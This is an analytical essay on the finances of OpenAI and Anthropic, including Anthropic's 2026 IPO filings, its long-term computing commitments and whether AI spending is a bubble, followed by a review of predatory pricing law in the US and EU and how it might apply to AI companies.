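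Whether a model earns back its development cost depends on how long it stays ahead of competitors. Suppose a company spends $6 billion developing a model that it sells for a year. The model earns $1 billion of gross profit a month until a competitor matches it, and $250 million a month after that. The company recovers the $6 billion only if the model stays ahead for at least four months.

| Time before a competitor matches the model | Gross profit over the year | After the $6 billion of development |
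|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $12.0 billion | +$6.0 billion |
| 4 months | $6.0 billion | 0 |
| 19 days | $3.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Some customers do switch this quickly. 虎嗅 cites figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. Opus 5.5 took 33.4 percent of spending there in its fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, had 5.9 percent in early December, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the same stage. These figures overstate how easily customers leave, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to change models. A company that has trained its staff on ChatGPT and connected it to its own records would find switching harder.

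OpenAI's lead among ordinary users has lasted longer. In March it reported that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next AI app. But one person's use of ChatGPT does little directly to make it more useful to others, so habit protects OpenAI's lead more than a network effect does. Each of these users also brings in little money, and the business customers who spend the most compare models carefully.

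Scale lets OpenAI spread the cost of research over more customers, as Netflix does with its catalogue. Its richest competitors have the same advantage and can also pay for research from other profits, much as Google did when it entered cloud computing late. Amazon, an investor and supplier, is also a competitor, having released its own AI model in December. OpenAI's size therefore protects it well against a new startup, but much less against Google, Amazon or Anthropic.

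### The case for the spending

OpenAI describes its strategy as a loop. More computing produces better models, which lead to better products and more revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing. It compares the build-out with electricity, highways and the internet, which also needed huge investment before most of their benefits arrived.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 support this account. Revenue rose by almost 50 percent, business sales doubled, and the loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than a quarter. OpenAI had also not yet reached its long-run size. If revenue reached $350 billion in 2030 at today's gross margin, the company would have about $135 billion a year to spend on research and everything else. It spent about $34 billion a year on research at the first-quarter rate, so it could then spend several times as much and still make a profit.

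Slowing down would also hurt OpenAI. If it trained fewer models while Google and Anthropic kept up their pace, its customers would have less reason to stay, and it would still owe its suppliers.

The fourth quarter is worse for the argument. OpenAI spent more on research than ever and released GPT-6.2, but its annualised revenue did not grow. Several early testers disliked the model, and the Wall Street Journal's sources gave its poor reception as one reason for the flat sales. A better model raises revenue only if customers prefer it to competing products at the time, and OpenAI cannot ensure that by buying more computing.

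### The case that it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay prices that later profits cannot justify. The technology may still be useful, as the internet was after the dot-com crash.

To justify its current valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need roughly $200 billion of yearly revenue, four times its present annualised revenue. This assumes that OpenAI eventually matches Netflix, which kept about 24 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit in 2025, and that investors then pay 25 times its yearly profit. Even then, today's investors would earn no return, because the company would be worth only what it is valued at now.

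Sceptics also argue that circular financing makes demand look stronger than it is, since some of the money OpenAI spends on chips and data centres came from the companies that sell them. They are partly right about demand for chips and data centres, but the suppliers' money does not explain why 100 million people and businesses pay for ChatGPT.

Lenders have become nervous. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record in early December as worries about OpenAI grew, according to a Reuters report cited by 虎嗅. In August, Nvidia and six financial firms announced a $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure, but they had not invested any of it by 19 November. On 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. Nvidia also had other problems that week.

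The evidence of a bubble is stronger for OpenAI than for AI as a whole. While OpenAI's revenue did not grow, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, so customers were still buying more AI, but from a different supplier. If OpenAI missed its forecasts, other companies could rent some of the data centres built for it, though probably at lower prices.

The losses would then spread further than WeWork's did, because OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed, given guarantees and bought shares, relying on its growth. Oracle's bondholders and Nvidia's shareholders would bear part of a shortfall at OpenAI, even if they never chose to buy its shares.

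## Anthropic: fast growth on long-term computing contracts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026 while making a small operating profit. It has signed contracts worth about $900 billion, mostly for computing, although most of its revenue comes from customers who can leave at short notice. Its operating losses have been small so far because most of the payments that depend on future growth are due later.

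### The IPO

Investors first saw the company's accounts on 26 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed three amendments in November before going public. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a day before it set the price.

The shares began trading on 19 November and the sale closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion before fees, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to seven partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic would have raised about $15 billion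 more if it had sold the public shares at that price.

Existing shareholders sold only 2 percent of the shares in the public offering, so nearly all the money went to the company. Suppliers also provided a smaller share of the money than they did at OpenAI. The seven partners put up 22 percent of what Anthropic raised, while Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged 90 percent of OpenAI's round in March. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, already had a stake.

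Investors accepted a degree of founder control at Anthropic that had put them off WeWork. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. But a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally appoints a majority of the directors.

Anthropic would have to grow much more to justify its share price. If it had Netflix's profit margin and were valued at 25 times yearly profit, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, it would need about $250 billion of yearly revenue to be worth $1.5 trillion. That is almost four times its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026.

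### Businesses that pay by use

The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from its filings, mostly as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | Anthropic's net loss | OpenAI's revenue |
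|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −1.7 | 14.4 | 5.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 | 66.3 | about 6.7 |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 | 23.3 | 10.0 |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this was partly because of the quality of its models. He writes that people disliked several Claude releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that business use falls in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic's annualised revenue did rise by $10 billion in October.

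Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large companies. Business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, and about 250 spent more than $10 million.

Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. This means that the customers measured now spend about nine times as much in total as they did a year ago, counting those who left as spending nothing. If the measure covered all of Anthropic's revenue, these customers would account for about $12 billion of the $17 billion in the third quarter, and newer customers for the rest.

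Customers can also cut their spending as quickly as they raised it. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth in usage more than made up for the loss.

### Why the net loss reached $104 billion

In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion. Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

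Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion through notes they can exchange for shares at $20 each, or 500 million shares in total. If the share price rises to $60, the notes are worth $30 billion. A company that records the notes at their current value must then report a $20 billion loss, although it has paid nobody, and the loss grows if the share price rises further.

The table breaks down Anthropic's net loss in billions of dollars. The half-year revaluation figure comes from Blake (2026), *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, and the nine-month figure from the Associated Press (2026), *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The remaining items are calculated by subtraction and would include items such as interest and tax.

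| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revaluing convertible notes | 72.4 | about 22 | 94 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Remaining items | 7.6 | about 1 | about 9 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |

Operations therefore caused about 1 percent of the net loss. The largest quarterly loss came in the second quarter, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Amazon is a shareholder, and the same rise in value accounted for most of its large non-operating income that quarter.

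The revaluation still matters to shareholders, because they own a smaller part of the company than they would if Anthropic had waited and sold shares at the higher price. But it doesn't show whether selling AI is profitable, and it will stop once the notes convert to shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted for practical purposes.

Cash flow was better than either measure of loss. Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Share-based pay, which uses no cash, explains part of the gap. The timing of payments may explain more of it, as it did at Amazon.

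By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion since its founding. OpenAI expects to burn more than four times that in 2026 alone. Blake puts Anthropic's cash at $112.4 billion, a figure that probably leaves out short-term investments.

### What the adjusted margin leaves out

Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 19 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. The third-quarter figure replaces the 11 percent that Bloomberg reported before Anthropic filed its results.

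The adjustment removes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. At 15 percent, the adjusted profit for the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, compared with an operating loss of $0.6 billion. The $3.1 billion difference consists of $2.0 billion for donation matching and about $1.1 billion of share-based pay.

Share-based pay is a real cost, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its staff more in cash. If the donation charge does not recur, the best measure of the quarter is an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, which counts share-based pay as an expense. If Anthropic keeps matching donations on this scale, its operating loss is the fairer measure.

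### Short-term and long-term computing

The adjusted margin fell mainly because computing became more expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing it had rented at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost a third less under long-term contracts, Anthropic would have paid $3.3 billion for it and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

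Anthropic paid extra to serve customers at once instead of turning them away. Amazon made a similar choice in 1999 when, to be sure of delivering its Christmas orders, it built too many warehouses.

Long contracts lower the price of computing, but the company must keep paying even if its demand falls. Suppose a company needs 100 units of computing, which cost $1.50 each to rent short-term or $1 each under a five-year contract. If it uses all 100, the contract saves $50. If demand falls to 60 units, short-term rental costs $90, while the contract still costs $100. The contract is the better choice only if the company expects to use at least two thirds of the capacity.

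Anthropic has mostly chosen long contracts. It is also building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to replace much of the short-term computing.

### Payments up to 2045

On 2 November Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

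Under these contracts, Anthropic must pay three cloud companies about $276 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Another $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that the parties have yet to meet, such as a supplier finding finance for a data centre, or belongs to contracts with a right to terminate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

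The $447.5 billion covers the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it has promised to spend, on average, about 50% more each year than it now takes in, before paying its staff or any other costs.

About $70 billion of the payments falls due in the first twelve months, and the rest averages $116 billion a year. The table shows what Anthropic's annualised revenue would be at the end of 2027 under different growth paths, and how much would remain after $116 billion of payments.

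| Growth after the third quarter of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Left after payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | −$48 billion |
| Growth rate falls by two thirds each quarter | $85 billion | −$32 billion |
| Growth rate halves each quarter | $103 billion | −$13 billion |
| Steady 20 percent a quarter | $169 billion | +$53 billion |

The growth rate fell by two thirds in the third quarter, from 144 to 47 percent. If it kept falling at that pace, Anthropic would soon have to draw on its savings. The $10 billion rise in October suggests growth will hold up better than that, but Anthropic told investors that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

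### How long the cash would last

Anthropic has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales in November brought in another $117.6 billion, for a total of about $264 billion before fees.

If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, and costs other than computing came to $20 billion a year, about twice the rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take in $288 billion and pay out $533 billion. It could barely cover the $245 billion gap, and would then have little money left while owing almost as much again for later years. If revenue fell by a third, the gap would be about $340 billion and the money would run out before the end of 2030.

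These calculations treat the credit line as cash and leave out the contracts without a fixed price. They also assume that Anthropic would keep paying every supplier in full, although a company in trouble would use its termination rights and try to renegotiate its other contracts. Anthropic could survive several years without growth, so the main danger is a large fall in revenue.

At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments, which would cover less than two months of Anthropic's computing bill for the next year. Anthropic has offered lower prices to get more of them to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

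WeWork had $4.0 billion of commitments from members against $47.2 billion of future rent, or about $1 for every $12. Anthropic has $1 for every $83. The comparison makes Anthropic look worse than it is, because WeWork's operating losses were almost as large as its revenue and WeWork needed the money from its IPO to keep operating. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can also use spare capacity for research, which in the first half took about four times as much of its computing budget as serving customers did.

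Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company orders too little computing, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it sees about a 90% chance of growing faster than planned. This rule is sensible, but it depends on sound forecasts, which are hard to make for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year. A general slump in demand for AI would also hurt the suppliers with whom Anthropic would need to renegotiate its contracts.

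### Is Anthropic blitzscaling?

Hoffman and Yeh's definition of blitzscaling does not mention losses, so Anthropic could still fit it with an operating result near zero. The company clearly puts speed ahead of efficiency when it rents expensive computing at short notice. Whether it does so under uncertainty depends on the part of the business.

Anthropic's current sales look like fastscaling. Existing customers have greatly increased their spending, and the company knows roughly what it costs to serve them. Its computing contracts for the late 2020s are blitzscaling, because Anthropic is committing money long before it can know what customers will want or pay. Amazon had a similar split in 1999 between its book business and its newer shops.

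Anthropic meets most of Hoffman and Yeh's conditions. The market is very large, competitors are growing fast, and investors have provided plenty of money. Businesses pay more for the product than it costs to serve them, which is better evidence of product-market fit than free or subsidised use. In the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's direct costs were 61 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

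Anthropic has yet to meet one condition, a lasting lead. OpenAI reached large scale first, and Anthropic overtook it in one quarter by selling models that businesses preferred. This is evidence against first-scaler advantage in AI, and OpenAI or Google could win the same customers in the same way. Habit and the difficulty of switching keep some customers, as with ChatGPT, but there is little network effect.

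Anthropic's answer is that AI will speed up its own development, as better models help researchers build still better ones. Mowshowitz calls this the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without this speed-up. A large enough lead gained this way could sustain itself, as a network effect does. But OpenAI is also trying to automate its research, and Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own.

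Google and Microsoft would lose in two ways if Anthropic did not grow as expected, because they have sold it computing for years ahead and have also bought its shares. A fall in demand for Claude would reduce the value of those shares and put their largest contracts in doubt at the same time. Other suppliers have to borrow to build the data centres Anthropic has ordered, and whether they can repay their lenders depends on Claude's customers, most of whom have made no commitment beyond the current month.

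## Pricing below cost under competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices to win customers, and Uber and WeWork sold at a loss for years to do the same. Competition authorities usually welcome low prices, but predatory pricing is an exception. A company engaged in predatory pricing sells below its own costs until its rivals leave the market or stop undercutting it. It then charges more than it could in a competitive market, for long enough to earn back its losses. Lawyers and economists disagree about how often this works, and about whether investors can profit from the attempt even when it fails.

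### The argument that it never pays

In 1958 the economist John McGee examined the trial record of Standard Oil, the company that had once dominated American oil refining. He found little evidence that it had driven out rivals by selling at a loss, and argued that it would have been foolish to try. Other economists linked to the University of Chicago developed this argument into what became known as the Chicago School critique.

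In a price war the largest company loses the most because it sells the most at the low price, as happened when Uber cut fares to compete with Lyft. Its rivals can borrow to survive the price war or close until it ends. When the company raises its price, closed rivals can reopen and new competitors will enter. The company would have done better to buy its rivals at the start.

Studies of American lawsuits disagree about how common predatory pricing was. Roland Koller's 1971 study suggested it was rare. In the 23 cases where he could reach a clear conclusion, he found seven attempts, of which four succeeded. *Predatory Pricing* (2000), by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, cites a later study of many of the same cases that found predatory pricing in 27 out of 40. Both counts leave out rivals that settled or sold out to the company attacking them. For much of Koller's period, a large company that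 kept undercutting a small local one was very likely to lose in court, so few would have tried it.

### Three ways to frighten off a rival

McGee assumed that rivals and their lenders know everyone's costs. Since the 1980s, economists have built models without that assumption in which selling at a loss can be profitable overall.

Pricing below cost can drive out a rival by cutting off its finance. A bank can see that a borrower's profits have collapsed, but it can't tell whether the borrower is badly run or a competitor is selling at a loss, so it stops lending. Wansley and Weinstein describe a case in Sacramento in the 1980s, where the local cable television monopoly cut its prices drastically after a well-funded competitor had built a network. The competitor's backers stopped funding it, and it left the market.

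A company can also build a reputation for pricing below cost to drive out newcomers. Suppose it operates in 20 cities and earns an extra $2 million a year in each city where it has no competitor. If it loses $10 million driving a newcomer out of one city, it needs five years to recover the loss there. But if this deters newcomers from entering the other 19, it also protects $38 million a year.

A company can also drive out rivals by misleading them about its costs. It persuades them that it has found a cheaper way to operate and then cuts its prices sharply. They leave because they think they can't match its costs.

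Bolton and colleagues also collect historical cases. Shipping companies in the China trade once sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid a newcomer. Match monopolies in Canada and Britain sold special cheap brands only where a new competitor was operating, and withdrew them once the competitor had left or sold its business. These cases show that companies have used such tactics, though not how often.

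### The American test

American courts used to be much friendlier to companies hurt by their rivals' price cuts. In 1967 the Supreme Court sided with Utah Pie, a Salt Lake City maker of frozen pies that had sued three national companies for undercutting it, although its sales had grown and it had stayed profitable. In a 1975 article, the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed a stricter rule, that a price be unlawful only if it was below average variable cost, which is the cost per unit of materials and other inputs that a company needs more of as it sells more. Plaintiffs won as many as 78 percent of reported cases before the article and 8 percent in the seven years after it.

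The U.S. Supreme Court then adopted much of the Chicago School's reasoning in *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of selling cheaply for about twenty years to drive them out. The Court treated the alleged losses as an investment, which makes sense only if later monopoly profits repay it with interest. It doubted that any such plan existed because RCA and Zenith, both American, still had the largest market shares after two decades. It also cited a consensus that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

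The current U.S. test comes from the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), a dispute over cheap cigarettes. A plaintiff must show that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses, or a "dangerous probability" of doing so in a monopolisation case. The Court reasoned that customers simply get lower prices if the losses are not recouped, and that companies would be afraid to cut prices if such cases were too easy to win.

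Interest makes losses harder to recoup. Suppose a company loses $100 million a year for three years and its investors require a return of 10 percent. At the end of the third year, it has $331 million to recoup. If it then earns an extra $60 million a year, recouping that amount will take more than eight years. If it earns only an extra $30 million a year, it will never recoup the losses, because the required return on $331 million is $33 million a year.

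Losses from below-cost pricing are harder to recover when a company shares its market. Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12 percent of cigarette sales, so to recover each $1 it lost, it would have needed higher prices to bring the whole industry about $9.

According to Bolton and colleagues, no plaintiff won a predatory pricing case on the merits in federal court between 1993 and 2000. Wansley and Weinstein call the test for predatory pricing nearly impossible to satisfy, though they cite a scholar who notes that some plaintiffs have since won cases or obtained large settlements.

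The outcome of a below-cost pricing case can depend heavily on the judge's view of network effects, as two claims against Uber show. In 2020 a federal court in California let Sidecar's claim go forward because Uber's larger network might prevent even Lyft from keeping Uber's prices down. The following year the same court rejected a claim by Flywheel, another competitor, because it had not explained why Lyft could not keep those prices down. The second decision fits the economics of ride-hailing better, since a much larger fleet shortens the average wait by only about a minute.

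### European law

In the European Union, a plaintiff does not have to prove recoupment, meaning that the company could later recover its losses. The Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a dominant company abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, are unlawful if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In 2009 the court upheld a fine against a subsidiary of France Télécom for selling broadband at a loss, without requiring such proof. It reasoned that customers lose a choice when a dominant company drives out a rival, even if the company never recovers its losses.

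The other main difference is that European law applies only to companies that are already dominant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which came into force in October, explain how it will judge dominant companies' attempts to exclude rivals. Under the guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). A blitzscaling start-up could therefore do most of its damage before the rules applied to it. American law reaches slightly further because it also covers attempts to monopolise a market.

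The European Commission's draft guidelines would have let it presume that predatory pricing excludes competitors, leaving the company to prove otherwise. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes a retreat from this position after heavy criticism. Freshfields' *European Commission's new Guidelines for assessing exclusionary abuses of dominance* (2026), however, describes changes only "around the edges". Abbott complains in *Competing Too Well* (2026) that the Commission still has considerable room to treat vigorous competition as unlawful.

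### Venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein argue that American courts have overlooked a form of predatory pricing, which they call venture predation. Venture capitalists fund a start-up so that it can sell at a loss, undercutting its rivals until it dominates the market. The venture capitalists, and often the founders, then sell their shares to investors who believe that the start-up can recoup its losses.

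Early investors can profit even if the company never recoups its losses. Suppose a start-up has 100 million shares. A venture fund pays $20 million for 20 million of them, and the founders own the rest. Other private investors later pay $1 billion for 50 million new shares, and the company spends all its money on selling below cost.

By the time the company goes public, its rivals have left the market. Investors see a one in four chance that it can raise prices permanently, which would make each share worth $84. Otherwise each share will be worth $4. The expected value is therefore $24 a share, and the fund sells at that price. The company then finds that it can't raise its prices.

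| | Paid | Received, or value of shares still held | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | $20 million | $480 million | +$460 million |
| Later private investors | $1,000 million | $200 million | −$800 million |
| Buyers of the fund's shares | $480 million | $80 million | −$400 million |
| Founders | 0 | $320 million | +$320 million |

Together they are $420 million worse off, because the company never earned back that much of the $1.02 billion, but the fund still made 24 times its money.

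Uber's early shareholders were able to sell shares before the IPO. Benchmark sold about $900 million worth in 2018, and Kalanick sold $1.4 billion worth around the same time. When the company went public a year later, its executives told investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25 percent once "competitive pressures" had eased.

Venture-backed companies also have the advantage of secrecy. A listed company that sold at a loss for years would have to publish its accounts and explain them to analysts. A start-up can agree to such losses with its investors in a private board meeting, and rivals can't easily tell whether its low prices come from low costs or from subsidies.

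### How well the theory stands up

An obvious objection is that later investors should see through the strategy and refuse to buy shares. Wansley and Weinstein reply that this objection relies on hindsight, an argument they also make in defence of WeWork's backers, and that Uber might have kept its lead over Lyft if it had avoided its scandals.

In the example, the buyers who paid $24 a share paid a reasonable price if the odds really were one in four. In that case, however, recoupment was a real possibility, and the strategy is ordinary predatory pricing in which early investors take their profit sooner. If the true chance was only one in twenty, a share was worth $8, and the fund's profit depended on the buyers' mistake. Buyers can learn from such mistakes, and stock market investors turned WeWork down once they saw its accounts. Wansley and Weinstein accept that the strategy is vulnerable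 around an IPO.

Their theory does expose a gap in the American test. A court asks whether one company was likely to recoup its losses, and a one-in-four chance may not be enough. A venture fund owns shares in many companies and can do very well if one in four succeeds. Investors may therefore have reason to back a series of attempts, even if a court would dismiss each one as unlikely to work.

Another objection is that start-ups sell below cost for innocent reasons, such as testing a product or attracting a first group of users. Wansley and Weinstein answer that the pricing at Uber, WeWork and Bird was "targeted and sustained". Their evidence of targeting is good for WeWork, which opened beside its competitors and wrote to their customers, but weaker for Uber, which cut fares for everyone and told investors that it would generally match rivals' incentives even at a loss. Two companies can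 also keep subsidising for years because whichever stops first would lose customers to the other.

Uber may also have won on merit. Wansley and Weinstein reply that its app, its disregard of taxi rules and its use of drivers' own cars were all easy to copy. That explains why Uber had no lasting advantage over Lyft, but it doesn't show that subsidies alone beat the taxis, since Uber's drivers spent more of their time carrying passengers than most taxi drivers did.

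Finally, investors other than venture capitalists could finance the same strategy. Wansley and Weinstein agree, but think venture capitalists are the most likely to do so because they are used to large losses and need a few huge successes. Their account fits the 2010s, but it fits AI less well because much of OpenAI's money has come from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

### Proposals for reform

Wansley and Weinstein would prefer American courts to drop the recoupment requirement. They doubt courts will, so they suggest letting plaintiffs meet the requirement by proving that investors believed the company would recoup its losses. Investors' willingness to fund heavy losses for years would count as evidence, alongside other signs of predation.

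Investors' patience with losses doesn't distinguish a predator from any other company that loses money while it grows. SoftBank's patience with Coupang, whose warehouses eventually lowered its costs, would have counted as evidence too. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on the other evidence, such as internal plans to eliminate a particular rival.

They also want courts to recognise that network effects can keep out new competitors, and to investigate whether leading venture firms have agreed not to fund a company's rivals. Finally, they would require large private companies to publish basic accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was considering such a rule in 2022, by which time more than 1,000 private companies were valued above $1 billion.

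Publishing accounts seems the most promising of these ideas, because it would not discourage honest price cuts. If a company's accounts showed that it was losing money on every sale, lenders would have less reason to give up on its rivals. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its losses comes from documents leaked to journalists.

### Finding customers or removing rivals

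Bolton and colleagues define a predatory price as one that maximises profit only because it weakens competition. A practical test is whether the low price would be profitable if every rival stayed in the market.

Suppose a service costs $10 a month to provide and normally sells for $12. A start-up charges new customers $6 a month for the first three months, losing $12 on each. It then earns $2 a month from each customer and breaks even six months later, whatever its rivals do. If it charges $6 a month for three years, it loses $144 per customer and needs another six years at $12 to recover. Few customers will stay that long, so the longer offer makes sense only if the company expects to charge much more than $12 later or its costs are about to fall.

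Network effects make it harder to tell predatory pricing from legitimate subsidies, because a new platform may have to subsidise users until enough have joined. Bolton and colleagues would accept such subsidies for as long as the company reasonably needs them to build its network. Wansley and Weinstein admit there is no easy way to tell when that period ends.

A free service is not necessarily priced below cost. Google Maps is free to its users, but advertisers pay for it, and a court would have to count the revenue from both groups.

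The clearest sign of predation is a price aimed at one rival. Amazon's price war with Quidsi over diapers looks more like the pricing of the old match brands than Uber's general fare cuts do.

### Which costs count for an AI model

*Brooke Group* left open which measure of cost to use, because both sides had agreed on average variable cost. The choice could decide a case about AI, since training a model is expensive and running it for each job is fairly cheap. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion training a model that does 1 billion jobs before a better one replaces it. Each job uses $4 of computing, and the developer's other costs come to $1 a job. If it charges $10 a job, its price is above average variable cost but below its average total cost of $13.

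| Measure | What it includes | Cost per job | Is $10 below cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variable cost | Computing for each job | $4 | No |
| Average avoidable cost | What the company would save by not doing the jobs, once it has trained the model | $4 | No |
| Long-run average incremental cost | Computing and training | $12 | Yes |
| Average total cost | Computing, training and a share of head office | $13 | Yes |

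The lower measures of cost are suited to judging a single price cut, because once the model exists, each job brings in $6 more than it costs and the developer would be worse off refusing it. But a rival with the same costs could not keep training new models if prices stayed at $10, so the higher measures are better for judging a policy that lasts for years.

By the lower measures of cost, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell above cost overall, because they take in more than they spend on serving customers. With research included, OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Even a company that sells above cost overall could lose money on individual products, such as a fixed-price subscription for someone who uses it all day.

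Long-term computing contracts also make it harder to say which costs are variable. If a developer rents chips by the hour, its rent rises with each job and counts as a variable cost. If it has already committed to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, it could argue that another job costs almost nothing. The same price might then be below variable cost for a company that rents by the hour and above it for one with a five-year contract.

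Start-ups that build products on other companies' AI models are more likely to sell below variable cost, because they pay a fee each time a customer uses the product. *Surviving AI Price Wars Without Destroying Your Business* (Erten, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes newcomers who spend investors' money to win customers with low prices. Few of them are close to dominant, so neither American nor European law is likely to stop them.

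Start-ups may be in more danger from their suppliers. If a developer charges a start-up $30 a month for the use of its model and sells its own version of the product for $20, the start-up can't compete. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and in Europe it can be unlawful for a dominant company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it is generally lawful unless the retail price is itself predatory.

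### Whether an AI company could recoup

A developer that drove out its rivals would still compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If cloud companies can run a good open model for $5 a job, the developer can charge $15 only if customers think its own model is worth $10 more. Some customers will think so for difficult work, but for routine work the open model keeps the price down. Under *Brooke Group*, a court could dismiss the case because new sellers can enter the market easily.

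This protection depends on companies continuing to train open models and give them away, which earns them little directly, and on there being enough chips to run those models. A rival could also lose its customers by leaving only temporarily, since some businesses would stay with whichever supplier they had connected to their records.

For now, a predatory pricing case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably fail in the United States because neither has shown signs of lasting power over prices. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in one quarter, and rivals have matched new models within weeks. In Europe it would probably fail earlier, because it would be hard to show that either company is dominant.

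The strongest argument that losses on AI could be recouped involves the cloud companies. Wansley and Weinstein cite the legal scholar Christopher Leslie, who argues that a company can lose money on one product and earn it back on another that customers use with it. A cloud company could fund an AI developer's losses and recover the money by selling computing to the developer and its customers. The price of AI might then never rise, and a court that looked only at AI prices would miss the recoupment.

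### O'Reilly's "Uber problem"

O'Reilly thinks the harm starts well before anyone raises prices. In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, he compares venture capitalists to central planners because they choose the winners through their funding before customers can, as he thinks they did in ride-hailing. In the dot-com boom, by contrast, he says investors spread smaller sums over thousands of companies, and Google raised only $36 million in venture capital.

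He writes that Tesla and SpaceX were right to spend heavily because they built factories, batteries and rockets, while Uber and Lyft used their money to buy customers. By that standard OpenAI looks more like Tesla, because in the first quarter of 2026 it spent about two and a half times as much on research as on the direct cost of its products.

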